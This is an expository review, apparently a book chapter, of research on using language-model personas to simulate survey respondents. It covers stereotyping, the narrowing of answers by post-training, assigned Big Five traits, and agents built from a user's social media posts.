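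An automatic analysis of the personas' wording found more positive sentiment in the descriptive ones, which were full of words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioned hardship. Li and colleagues suggest that this positive tone helps explain the skewed answers, although they did not test the link. A simpler possibility is that the model gives too many personas left-wing views and then votes accordingly.

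That can't be the whole explanation. When Li and Yao reused these personas with GPT-4.1, the objective ones already produced more Democratic votes than the basic ones in all nine states, and the number of correctly predicted winners fell from eight to five. Objective personas contain no political views, so the model must have either chosen incomes and occupations that suggest a Democrat or inferred too much from them. The drift also isn't always to the left. Li and colleagues found one model, Yi-34B, that leaned clearly to the right.

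Newer models do not clearly produce less stereotyped personas. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) describes an audit of 120,000 personas from 12 models, which measured how strongly identity (name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation) was associated with social class, education, occupation and interests. GPT-4o had the weakest associations on average, and OpenAI's older models as a group had weaker associations than its GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 series. Some association is realistic, since occupations do differ by gender, so the model with the weakest associations is not necessarily the most accurate.

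### Writing about a group and writing by it

A second suggested cause is the training text. Authors rarely mention their own race, gender or disability when they write about something else, so a phrase such as "a blind person" is more likely to appear in text about blind people than in text by them, and sighted people wrote much of that text. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that a model told to speak as a member of a group will tend to reproduce what outsiders think of that group, which they call misportrayal. Their paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, is the most direct test of the idea.

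The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models) answered each question 100 times as a member of each group. The researchers then compared the models' answers with each of the two sets of human answers, using six measures of similarity ranging from shared words to the distribution of opinions.

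The first question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of these for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. Two political questions gave 48 comparisons for each identity, and the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women and only 15 for White people. The pattern did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to rephrase one more positively, because identity made little difference to anyone's answers on those tasks.

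The result for White people fits the explanation well. White Americans write plenty of text but seldom mention that they are White, so text that mentions White people as a race is often written by someone of another race.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the label "Black man" with a name that is common among Black men, such as Darnell Pierre. A name can appear as the byline on its owner's writing, while a group label appears mostly in what others wrote about the group. With names, the answers for Black men and women usually moved closer to those of real Black participants, but a gap remained and not every model improved. Names helped less for White men and women.

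These experiments show whom the models resemble, but not that the training text causes the resemblance. Another explanation is that the models and the outsiders were both told to speak as someone else and were given only that person's identity, so both would naturally emphasize it. A woman giving her own opinion on abortion has no such reason to mention that she is a woman. Names would help under this explanation too, because they make the identity less conspicuous.

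### Training that narrows the answers

Wang and colleagues found a second problem, which they call flattening. On nearly every measure, a model's answers for a group varied less than those of the group's real members. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions. When the models were answering as non-binary people, their responses often described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. Real participants were less uniform, and one used both "he" and "they".

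They attribute this to the way language models learn. Training rewards a model for producing likely text, so less common views disappear. As an account of the first stage of training, this is doubtful. The usual objective is to minimise the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_x p(x) \log q(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is how often a continuation $x$ really occurs and $q(x)$ is the probability that the model gives it. The minimum is at $q = p$, which means that a perfectly trained model would reproduce rare views as often as they occur. It would be penalised for always giving the most common one.

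Post-training, the later stage that turns such a model into a helpful assistant, is a more likely cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) begins with tasks that involve no opinions. GPT-4o was told to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, but it answered A in all 200 calls. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls.

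They then compared models before and after post-training. Their measure is the total variation distance, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the target. It was about 0.2 for the untuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the tuned ones. For OLMo-2, whose developers publish every intermediate version, they could follow the process step by step:

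| Stage of OLMo-2 | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Before post-training | 0.24 |
| After imitating example answers | 0.32 |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 0.41 |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 0.44 |

More training alone does not have this effect. A version of Qwen trained on trillions of additional words and symbols, mostly code, was no worse than the original. The researchers also added post-training's weight changes to the untuned model in steps, and the distance grew with each step. This is good evidence that post-training causes much of the narrowing, at least in small open models. But the untuned models were also inaccurate, and all of them failed the two hardest tasks.

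The narrowing also affects opinions. Jang, Kim and Lee had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions, using demographic personas. When they repeated a sample of these prompts 50 times each, 57% of the combinations of persona and question produced the same answer every time. An agent that always gives the same answer loses most of the variety among the many people who fit a description like "a 46-year-old Republican woman with a college degree", although such consistency would be desirable in a copy of one person. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, the samples from GPT-5.4 retained about 24% of the variance in human answers, or roughly half the standard deviation.

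Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, does not fix this lack of variety. It makes all unlikely words more likely, including those that make no sense. When Wang and colleagues raised it from 1.0 to 1.4, GPT-4 began to produce gibberish, and its answers were still less varied than people's by the measures that take account of meaning. Changing the prompt works better. Jang, Kim and Lee shuffled the answer options and varied the wording of the question from call to call, which cut the error against the human survey by 21%. This variation comes from how the question is presented rather than from the persona, so it probably improves the totals more than the individual answers.

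### An attribute that affects every answer

A persona with a single attribute also makes that attribute prominent. In ordinary conversation, people mention facts about themselves because they are relevant, so a model trained on such text may treat whatever the prompt mentions as a clue to the answer. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 about immigration as a person with impaired vision, the speaker in one answer said they could not fully see the crowds at the border. The visually impaired participants had opinions about immigration, and such opinions hardly depend on seeing the border.

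In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) showed that short role descriptions produce stereotypes even on tasks where identity should make no difference. They gave models 19 personas, such as "a physically-disabled person" and "a lifelong Republican", and had them answer questions from 24 tests of knowledge and reasoning in subjects including mathematics, medicine, law and programming. When asked directly whether disabled people are worse at mathematics, ChatGPT 3.5 said it was not true. But it scored about a third lower when playing a physically disabled person than when playing an able-bodied one. In 58% of its errors, it declined to answer and gave the disability as the reason. The rest were ordinary mistakes, which can be recognised as bias only by comparing personas. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes made little or no difference.

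The prompts partly encouraged this behaviour, because one of the three instructed the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", which implies that abilities differ between personas. GPT-4 Turbo, the newest model in the experiment, was affected less. Its scores fell for 42% of the personas, compared with 80% for ChatGPT 3.5. All four models date from 2023, and today's models would probably not refuse a mathematics question on such grounds.

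The effect seems to persist in more recent models on opinion questions, since political views explained an outsized share of the variation in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. The Korean housing question is different because adding attributes to the prompt moved almost every agent to the same side, whatever the attributes were. The model seems to have reacted more to the presence of a personal description than to its content.

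### Names, interview formats and other ways to describe a person

If the labels in a prompt trigger stereotypes, a different wording might help. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested nine wordings with five open models and 15 combinations of race and gender. They combined three ways of assigning the role with three ways of conveying the identity:

| | Options |
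|---|---|
| Assigning the role | "You are a Hispanic woman"; "Think of a Hispanic woman"; a short exchange in which an interviewer asks about gender and race and the persona answers |
| Conveying the identity | A title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia"; a description such as "a Hispanic woman"; a category with its value, such as "a person of gender 'female'" |

The interview here is only a format. It contains the same few attributes as the other prompts and nothing that a real person said.

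The models first wrote descriptions of themselves in these roles. Lutz and colleagues counted marked words, words that occur significantly more often for one group than for White or male personas. Black personas called themselves "resilient" and mentioned "strength", Middle Eastern personas focused on faith, and non-binary personas focused on gender. Hispanic personas sometimes switched to Spanish even though the prompt was in English. Names and the interview format produced the fewest marked words in all five models and, in most cases, more varied descriptions.

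The second task was to answer 100 survey questions, so the answers could be compared with those of real people. The evidence for using names is weaker on this task. In the best model, OLMo-2-7B, the average distance from the human distribution fell from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt combined the interview format with an explicit label. With a name, it stayed at 0.14 in every format. Random answers scored 0.25. Names may therefore reduce stereotyped language simply because the model is less sure which group the person belongs to. For example, some surnames common among Black Americans led the model to describe a resident of Paris.

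Differences between models were larger than those between prompts. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, two of the largest, did worse on the survey than random answers. In 88% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B gave more than 99.9% probability to a single option. It often identified the most common opinion in a group but gave the others almost no probability, much like the post-trained models that Jang, Kim and Lee examined.

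Another way is to describe something other than the agent's demographic group. When researchers want varied answers, for example to collect possible objections to a new product, they often give agents different races, ages and genders. Wang and colleagues found that they never needed these demographic details to get the most varied answers. In three of their four models, random personas with details such as a cat named George and a liking for chicken and rice produced the widest range. In the fourth, star signs and Myers-Briggs personality types did well.

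An agent meant to copy a particular person needs true details about them. In *SPeCtrum*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 80 people to judge agents built from different parts of their own data. People found agents given a short essay about their daily routine, plus five things they loved and five they hated, more like themselves than agents given 19 demographic facts. Agents given all the data, including personality and values, seemed most like them. But people may recognise themselves in an agent that mentions their morning run, even if it would answer a new question differently from how they would.

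### Where demographic personas work

The strongest results in favour of demographic personas concern averages and differences, usually on subjects that divide people by party. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites a study in which Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate 70 experiments with human participants. The simulated effects correlated at 0.91 with the real ones. An effect is the difference between two conditions, so if the model makes all agents too liberal or too agreeable in both, much of the error cancels out. The correlation does not show whether the simulated effects were the right size.

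Models can also correctly predict which of two groups is more supportive of a policy. Besides their invented citizens, Jang, Min and colleagues built agents from the records of 498 real people who took part in a South Korean survey about two unfinished nuclear reactors. The personas gave age, sex, province, occupation and party. Where two groups differed by more than 5 points in the real survey, the models usually identified the one that was more in favour of finishing the reactors. However, their estimates of each group's support were off by 10 to 32 points on average. Overall, 57% of the respondents were in favour, while the models' estimates ranged from 29% to 89%.

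Unlike the invented citizens, these agents had a political party, which may explain why they got the directions right, although the questions also differed. Other studies also suggest that political attributes matter. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), only ideology and party, of the eight attributes tested, substantially reproduced differences between groups. The political scientists who tested ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023 found that a prompt with only political attributes was about as accurate as one that also included age, race, gender, education and income. So Marta's persona is probably useful for estimating how Republicans feel about Democrats, but much less useful for estimating how nurses feel about parental leave.

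Simpler methods can be more accurate than personas, even for group averages. Li and Yao predicted the votes of 2,882 real people from their personal attributes, without party or ideology. GPT-4.1 predicted 61.0% of the votes correctly and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, 64.8%, though the regression had learned from real votes. Jang, Kim and Lee asked GPT-4o to state directly what percentage of Americans would choose each option. This took one call per question instead of a hundred and reduced the distance from the survey results from 0.46 to 0.22. The model evidently had better information about the public than its personas' answers reflected. A researcher who only wants totals may therefore be better off without simulated people.

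### When a caricature stands in for a group

Researchers often simulate groups that are hard to recruit, but agents tend to be least reliable for these same groups. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compares two small open models with and without eight demographic attributes on American data from the World Values Survey. Adding the attributes did not clearly improve the answers overall and in many cases made them worse. Answers to most questions hardly changed, but a few questions and underrepresented groups accounted for a disproportionate share of the distortion.

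Wang and colleagues connect misportrayal to a long practice of speaking for others. Parents and carers have often spoken for autistic people and asked for medical treatment, while many autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. Researchers have blindfolded sighted people to study blindness, but someone blindfolded for an hour does not get around as a blind person does. An agent that sounds like an outsider's idea of a blind person would repeat this mistake, and a company that consults the agent might conclude that it no longer needs to ask blind people.

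Flattening causes a different harm by hiding disagreement within a group. If every simulated Black voter supports Harris, a campaign that relies on the simulation has no reason to find out what Black voters who don't support her want. A designer who reads responses from a hundred simulated non-binary users, all with the same complaint about pronouns, will not learn what other complaints non-binary users have. Wang and colleagues also object to using identities merely to add variety, because this treats race or gender as a fixed source of difference even where it is irrelevant to the question. They consider simulation easier to justify when it supplements human participants, for example in a pilot study, or when taking part would expose people to distressing material. They object most strongly to simulation for questions about what it is like to belong to a group, because the answers depend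 on having lived as a member of it.

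## Do assigned personality traits make an agent act like the person?

Age, gender and party reveal little about a single person, so many researchers add personality traits to the persona. They usually take them from the Big Five, which describes a person by a position on five continuous scales:

- Openness: curiosity, creativity and interest in what is new.
- Conscientiousness: being organised, hardworking and reliable.
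- Extraversion: being talkative, energetic and fond of company.
- Agreeableness: being cooperative, kind and trusting.
- Neuroticism: a tendency towards anxiety, anger and low mood.

Psychologists found these scales by looking for adjectives that go together when people rate personalities. They assumed that everyday language has words for the differences between people that matter. If so, a language model should be good at predicting how a "talkative" person writes.

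The Big Five Inventory, a common questionnaire, has 44 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Suppose Marta gives a 2 to "I see myself as someone who is talkative" and a 4 to a statement about being quiet. The second statement counts in reverse, so her 4 becomes 6 − 4 = 2. If her other answers about extraversion are similar, her mean is 2, which is 25 on a scale from 0 to 100:

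$$100 \times \frac{2 - 1}{5 - 1} = 25$$

A person's percentile is the share of people who score lower than they do. If most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable, someone who scores 65 out of 100 on agreeableness may be below average. A prompt that gives only "65 out of 100" doesn't specify whether 65 is a score or a percentile.

### From scores to a persona

The simplest method writes the scores into the prompt. For Marta, this might read:

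> On a scale from 0 to 100, you score 50 on openness, 80 on conscientiousness, 25 on extraversion, 60 on agreeableness and 20 on neuroticism.

The same scores as graded adjectives might read:

> You are neither uncreative nor creative. You are responsible and hardworking, silent and unenergetic, a bit altruistic and a bit cooperative, easygoing and emotionally stable.

The adjectives come from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* by Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), who collected 104 of them and used qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to set each trait to one of nine levels.

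"Unenergetic" seems a poor description of Marta, a nurse who works long shifts. Her extraversion score is low because she talks little, but the score also covers energy and excitement-seeking, and it doesn't show which part is low. The adjectives therefore describe a typical person with her score. In this sense, a score of 25 on extraversion is also a group label, and it can produce a stereotype of introverts just as "Republican" can produce a stereotype of Republicans.

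Templates can also present scores as explanations. *PersonaTwin* (Chen, Lalor and colleagues, 2025) built agents from health surveys with phrases such as "Because the person has high anxiety", which encourage answers that reflect the trait.

If the source person has never filled in a questionnaire, a model can estimate their traits from their writing. According to *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, earlier studies achieved only modest accuracy this way, mostly with social media text, and did better with interview transcripts. Any error in the estimate carries over to the agent. A researcher who has enough text to estimate the traits could instead put the text itself in the prompt.

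The last method is training on text from people with known scores. *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) used about 16,000 Reddit comments by users whose Big Five scores were available, and 30,000 artificial dialogues in which the speaker was high or low on one trait. A small network learned to convert the five scores into 64 "soft" tokens, which are lists of numbers that the language model reads as if they were words. Training on the Reddit examples adjusted the network so that these tokens made the user's real reply to another comment more likely. A second stage of training made the conversation more natural.

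To compare this with other methods, Cho and colleagues had pairs of agents with random trait profiles talk to each other. Human raters then judged which of the two had more of a given trait, where guessing would be right half the time, and how natural the dialogue was:

| Method (all with Llama-3-8B) | Correct judgements of the trait (%) | Naturalness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores written in the prompt | 73.3 | 74.4 |
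| Steering, which adds a direction for each trait to the model's internal activity | 78.5 | 20.2 |
| PsychAdapter, a trained module that adjusts the middle layers | 71.2 | 53.6 |
| DPG, a network that generates weight changes from the scores | 69.9 | 66.2 |
| FATE-5 | 78.7 | 67.8 |

With roughly 200 ratings per method, differences of a few points in the trait column may be due to chance, but the loss of naturalness from steering is too large for that. Plain numbers in the prompt did surprisingly well with human raters, although the language models that Cho and colleagues also used as judges were worse at detecting the trait in those dialogues. None of the agents represented a real person, so the comparison shows only that a reader can tell a higher score from a lower one.

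### How far a prompt moves the scores

*A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (Serapio-García and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) is the most thorough test of whether a model can take on an assigned level of a trait. It first checked whether personality questionnaires measure anything consistent in a language model. Each of 18 models answered two Big Five questionnaires under 1,250 combinations of short biographies and wordings. If both questionnaires measure the same traits, a combination that produces a high extraversion score on one should also produce a high score on the other. The average correlation between the two was 0.90 for GPT-4o and for Flan-PaLM 540B, an older Google model. It was about zero for versions of Llama 2 without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests.

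They then set one trait at a time to each of the nine levels and gave the models a 300-statement questionnaire. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the scores followed the levels closely, with average rank correlations of at least 0.80. The size of the change varied more. Scores ran from 1 to 5, so the largest possible difference between the lowest and highest levels was 4 points. The difference was 3.67 for Flan-PaLM 540B and at least 3 for GPT-4o, but only 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct.

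A real person has all five traits at once, and setting all five in a prompt proved harder than setting one. When the prompt set every trait to either "extremely low" or "extremely high", the difference between low and high scores shrank to about 2.5 points or somewhat more for the two best models. For a small model, Flan-PaLM 8B, the agreeableness score rose from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set only that trait, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when it set all five. The models in this study are several generations old, and current ones probably do better.

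Few people are extreme on all five traits, so an agent for Marta would need finer control. FATE-5 provides some evidence on this. On two questionnaires not used in its training, its scores missed the target by about 9 to 12 points out of 100 (root mean square error). However, the model had been trained on similar tests, using two other Big Five questionnaires and the answers that would fit each profile. *BIG5-CHAT* (2024) warns that using questionnaires both to create and to test a personality can bias the result. The adjective method has a similar problem. If a prompt describes an agent as silent and the agent then denies being talkative, this shows only that it understands the word.

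### From answers to actions

To test the models without questionnaires, Serapio-García and colleagues had the largest model from each family write social media updates under the same trait prompts. Separate software that estimates personality from text then rated the updates. The average rank correlation between the assigned level and the rating ranged from 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model. Flan-PaLM's updates often used words such as "hate", "depressed" and "stressed" when it was assigned extremely high neuroticism, and "happy" and "relaxing" when it was assigned extremely low neuroticism.

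The models' questionnaire scores also correlated with the personality in their posts, at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. Serapio-García and colleagues treat the higher correlation as support for their method, and it does show that the trait carries over into writing. But it may be too high for an agent meant to copy a person. People's posts reveal their personality only loosely, because people also write about things like train delays and birthdays, so an agent whose posts reveal more may be overacting. Part of the difference must come from the experiment's design, which spread the agents evenly from one extreme to the other. Most people are somewhere in the middle, and the wider spread raises the correlation.

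In one example from the study, the prompt set openness extremely low, and a generated update contained conservative political views that nobody had asked for. Assigning a trait can therefore lead to stereotyping by adding opinions the person doesn't hold. For example, an agent for an unadventurous person may oppose a wind farm that the person supports.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on choices they couldn't make just by describing themselves. In a card game where good cards earn points and bad ones lose them, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over. In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. Other tasks measured stereotyped associations, how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, and whether its confidence stayed the same when it was asked again.

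They first tested 12 instruction-tuned models without assigning any trait, to see whether the questionnaire scores predicted behaviour. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction expected from studies of people, where chance would give 50%. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

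They then gave agents either a trait persona or a default one, and used logistic regression to predict from an agent's scores or behaviour which one it had. The table shows the regression coefficients, where 0 means that the measure doesn't help with the prediction. Each range covers three wordings of the persona.

| Assigned trait | Questionnaire score for that trait | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
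| Self-regulation, or self-control | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

A coefficient of 3.6 means that a questionnaire score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds that the agent was assigned a trait persona by about 37. The highest coefficient for sycophancy, 0.32, multiplies those odds by only 1.4. So the personas changed how the agents described themselves but had little or no consistent effect on what they did.

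This doesn't prove that the agents were less consistent than people would be. The study checked whether an effect went in the expected direction, but didn't compare its size with that in people. An agreeable person might also give in only slightly more often than others in such a test. The personas consisted of trait words and weren't based on real people. The study also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer and might connect "self-controlled" with turning over fewer cards.

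Still, the contrast with the social media updates makes sense, because the adjective "anxious" comes close to specifying which words to put in a post but doesn't determine a number of cards. We should therefore expect trait prompts to affect tone more reliably than decisions.

*Human Simulacra* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap with agents playing 11 invented characters, each with a long life story. The best agent answered 88% of questions about its character correctly. Human judges also assessed what agents said they would do in 55 everyday situations, such as choosing between a famous, crowded restaurant and a familiar small one, and the best score was about 78%. But the questions in the first test covered facts such as the character's name and parents, so the gap partly reflects the difference between remembering a biography and applying it.

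### An introvert in every situation

Marta talks little in company, but she presumably talks a lot when she hands over her patients at the end of a shift. An agent told "you are silent" may give short answers in both settings. This is trait caricature, in which an agent shows a trait in every reply even though the person's behaviour varies with the situation.

Whole Trait Theory, a psychological account of this variation, treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states. An introvert is less extraverted on average than an extravert, but their distributions overlap, and both people's states change with their goals and surroundings. A faithful agent would need Marta's average and a similar spread around it.

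Researchers have measured parts of this. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, put agents with the same trait prompts into four kinds of conversation with a neutral partner. A word-counting program scored their language, including how much positive emotion it expressed:

| | Small talk | Refund dispute | Agreeing which artworks to save from a fire | Comforting someone |
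|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreeableness | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 10.3 |
| Low agreeableness | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

An agent assigned an agreeable personality used as many positive words when it played a buyer in an angry dispute as it did in friendly small talk. Most of the other word counts in the study were nearly as constant, which is what we would expect from a caricature. But a language model's ratings of the conversations differed more between high and low traits in small talk and the artwork task than in the dispute or when comforting someone, and the traits were also easiest for a separate classifier to tell apart in small talk. Han, Kwon and Gratch conclude that the agents adapt to context much like people. But the experiment included no human conversations, so it can't show whether the agents adapt as much as people do, and the word counts suggest that some habits don't adapt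 at all.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, asked instead whether a model's personality changes too much. They gave models a personality questionnaire before and after telling them about a place or a life event. After GPT-4o-mini was told about a divorce, its neuroticism score rose by 11.6 points and its extraversion score fell by 10.3, on scales with a maximum of 60. Yu and colleagues compare such shifts with averages from studies of people and conclude that models overreact to life events. The size of this overreaction is uncertain because the human and model figures do not appear to be on the same scale. The test also measures only what the model says about itself in each situation.

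These two results can both be true, because an agent may overreact when the prompt mentions a dramatic event and still fail to adjust to ordinary changes in who it is with or what it is doing. Neither study compares an agent with the person it is based on. That would require observing someone in many situations, for example by recording how much they talk in each, and placing their agent in the same situations. If the agent's behaviour varied much less than the person's, it would be a trait caricature even if its average behaviour matched the person's.

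### Too consistent to be one person

Agents can also be too consistent within a single questionnaire, where a real person might agree with one statement and reject a similar one. Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) found an early sign of this in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, which tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered personality questionnaires with patterns like those in human data. GPT-4 gave promising results with generic persona descriptions, but both models did poorly when given specific demographic profiles.

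*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) repeated this kind of test with 37 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who rated 68 statements about their performance at work, their engagement and their attitude to change. For 100 of them, the models received a profile with facts such as age, education, sector and whether the person was a manager. The profiles contained no trait scores, so the study can't show how such scores affect a model's answers.

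A simulated employee's answers varied less from statement to statement than a real employee's, with a standard deviation of 0.79 compared with 1.19. The simulated answers also blurred related concepts. In the simulated data, 67% of the pairs of questionnaire parts failed a standard psychological test of whether they measure different things, compared with 33% in the human data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesize that a model treats the whole profile as one tendency, such as "hardworking", and answers every related statement to match. If so, the model is creating its own caricature of the person's traits.

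The average effect of a role can be about right even when each simulated person is too uniform. Changing a profile from employee to manager, or the reverse, moved the models' answers by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing the gender hardly affected the answers, and gender made no significant difference among the real employees either.

This uniformity matters when the answers are used to study how attitudes relate to performance. A regression trained on simulated employees predicted real ones worse than guessing the average would ($R^2$ of −0.14, versus 0.28 after training on real people). On an overall score for resemblance to the human data, the best language model reached 0.81. A statistical model fitted to the other 163 employees, without any language model, reached 0.82, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89.

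### What trait scores add to a fuller persona

A direct test would run the same agent with and without trait scores and compare how well it answers held-out questions. A useful control would give Marta's agent somebody else's scores. If it did just as well with those, her own scores would be adding nothing specific to her. *PersonaTwin* comes close, testing eight combinations of information with data on more than 8,500 people. But it adds or removes demographic, behavioural and psychological data together, so we don't know how much the psychological data contributes.

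Indirect evidence suggests that general traits add little once the persona contains other information about the person. In the survey data Ahn and colleagues analysed, most lasting differences between people were in how they reacted to particular questions, and a broad disposition explains few of those reactions. Park and colleagues' interview agents could predict much of their source people's Big Five answers without being given the scores, so adding the scores would have been partly redundant. In simulations of how people change their beliefs, trait data did not improve the match with real people.

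Assigned traits may be more useful when they relate closely to the behaviour the agent has to reproduce. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) compares how closely agents can match individual players of several games when the prompt varies different sets of traits. Four economic traits fitted the players slightly better than all the Big Five traits together.

Trait scores are probably most useful when a researcher otherwise has only demographics, or when the agent's tone matters more than its decisions. For example, Marta's low extraversion score might make her agent's posts shorter and quieter.

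## How are agents built from a user's posts, and how well do they match the user?

People choose what they post on social media, so their posts can include details that no questionnaire would cover but leave out what a researcher wants to know.

Suppose Marta has an account. Her bio reads "Nurse. Ohio. Mostly tomatoes." She follows the county newspaper, her power company, two gardeners and a Republican senator, and she has written five posts:

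1. "Day four without power. Dad's oxygen runs off a generator and the generator runs off Dale's gas. Thank you, Dale."
2. "Tomatoes are in, two weeks late."
3. "If you come to the ER with a sunburn, bring a book."
4. "School meeting is Thursday, not Wednesday like the flyer says."
5. "These would go right beside my road." (She wrote this above a newspaper story about the planned turbines.)

A researcher wants to simulate the county's argument about the wind farm. Marta supports it, but she has never posted that.

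### From five posts to an agent

Most systems follow similar steps. They first collect the user's bio, followed accounts, posts, and counts such as the number of replies and followers.

The counts yield an activity level, which determines how often the agent takes part. In *MIDSim* the formula is

$$\text{act}_i = \text{Norm}(\log(1 + x_i))$$

where $x_i$ is the number of posts or interactions by user $i$, and Norm rescales the results to a common range. If the busiest user in the sample has posted 5,000 times and Norm divides by that user's value, Marta's activity level is $\log 6 / \log 5001 \approx 0.21$. Without the logarithm it would be 0.001, and her agent would hardly ever appear. The simulation then turns this level into the probability that the agent is online at a given step. A guess already enters here, because the formula infers how often Marta reads from how often she writes.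 She may look at the newspaper's account every morning.

A language model then summarises what the user cares about and how they write. For Marta it might list gardening, health care and local affairs, with a short, dry style. Few people would object to that, but many systems ask the model for more. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has a model infer each user's "likely identity" (a social or professional role). Schwager and colleagues ask for the user's worldview, including whom the user sides with and whom they oppose, and tell the model to write "with clarity and confidence". Five posts on subjects such as tomatoes and sunburn don't justify much confidence, though the prompt also includes an example of a vague, disengaged user, which may encourage some caution. From Marta's posts about the senator and the generator, a model might conclude that she is a conservative who values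 self-reliance. She does vote Republican, but the self-reliance is doubtful, since in one of those posts she thanks a neighbour for his help.

Once there is an event to react to, the system looks for relevant posts. *From Individuals to Crowds* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses BM25, which ranks posts by the words they share with the news item and gives rare words more weight. The word "turbines" in the headline leads it to Marta's fifth post, but it misses her first, which may be the best clue to her view. A search by embeddings, as in *MIDSim*, compares meanings and might connect a power cut with a plan to generate electricity.

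Next, a model labels the user's stance on the event as −1 (against), 0 (neutral) or 1 (for). "These would go right beside my road" could be a complaint or just news. A labeller that requires explicit evidence would choose 0, while one that considers the senator and the location might choose −1. Hardly any labeller would choose 1, which is Marta's real stance.

PolicySim repeats the labelling in each round of the simulation and smooths the result:

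$$s^t = \alpha s^{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{s}^t$$

Here $\bar{s}^t$ is the new label, $s^{t-1}$ is the previous score, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the previous score. The smoothing prevents one misreading from reversing the score, but it also makes a wrong first label slow to correct. If $\alpha$ is 0.8 and Marta starts at −1, her score doesn't become positive until the fourth label of 1 in a row.

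Finally, the system writes the results into a profile and stores posts as memories. Marta's agent might receive this:

> You are a nurse in Ohio. *(from the bio)* You are not very active online. *(computed from the number of posts)* You care about gardening, health care and local affairs, and you write short, dry posts. *(a model's summary)* You are a conservative who values self-reliance. *(a guess from one followed account and one post)* You oppose the wind farm planned beside your road. *(a guess, and wrong)*
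>
> You remember a power cut that lasted at least four days, when your father needed oxygen. *(from a post)*

The agent receives the guesses in the same form as the facts. Every sentence is based on something in Marta's account, but the stance is what most people would guess about a rural Republican without reading her posts. The labelling step can therefore introduce a stereotype into an agent even if the researcher never writes a demographic persona.

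### What the systems take from the data and what they invent

Two earlier systems, S³ and HiSim, shaped this kind of pipeline. In S³ (Gao and colleagues, 2023), agents represent users who read messages, update an emotional state, and then share or write something, according to *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026). HiSim (Mou, Wei and Huang, 2024) has 700 agents whose follow relations stay fixed. PolicySim, by Huang and colleagues, uses most of HiSim's architecture but has 1,000 agents, which can follow and unfollow one another.

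Newer systems differ in how much of the agent comes directly from the account:

| System | Taken from the account | Inferred or written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| SocialLLM (Zhang and colleagues) | Past posts that match the news item | Interests, language style, emotional tone, personality traits and values |
| PolicySim (Huang and colleagues) | Posts, hashtags, and ratios such as followers to followed accounts | Likely identity, interests, posting style, stance, and condensed memories |
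| *MIDSim* | Bio, social relations, activity level, posts | Interest tags and summaries of long histories |
| *Learning to Make Friends* | Groups of Facebook posts that share a topic and an opinion | Whole personas, with a worldview, goals, emotions and habits of argument |

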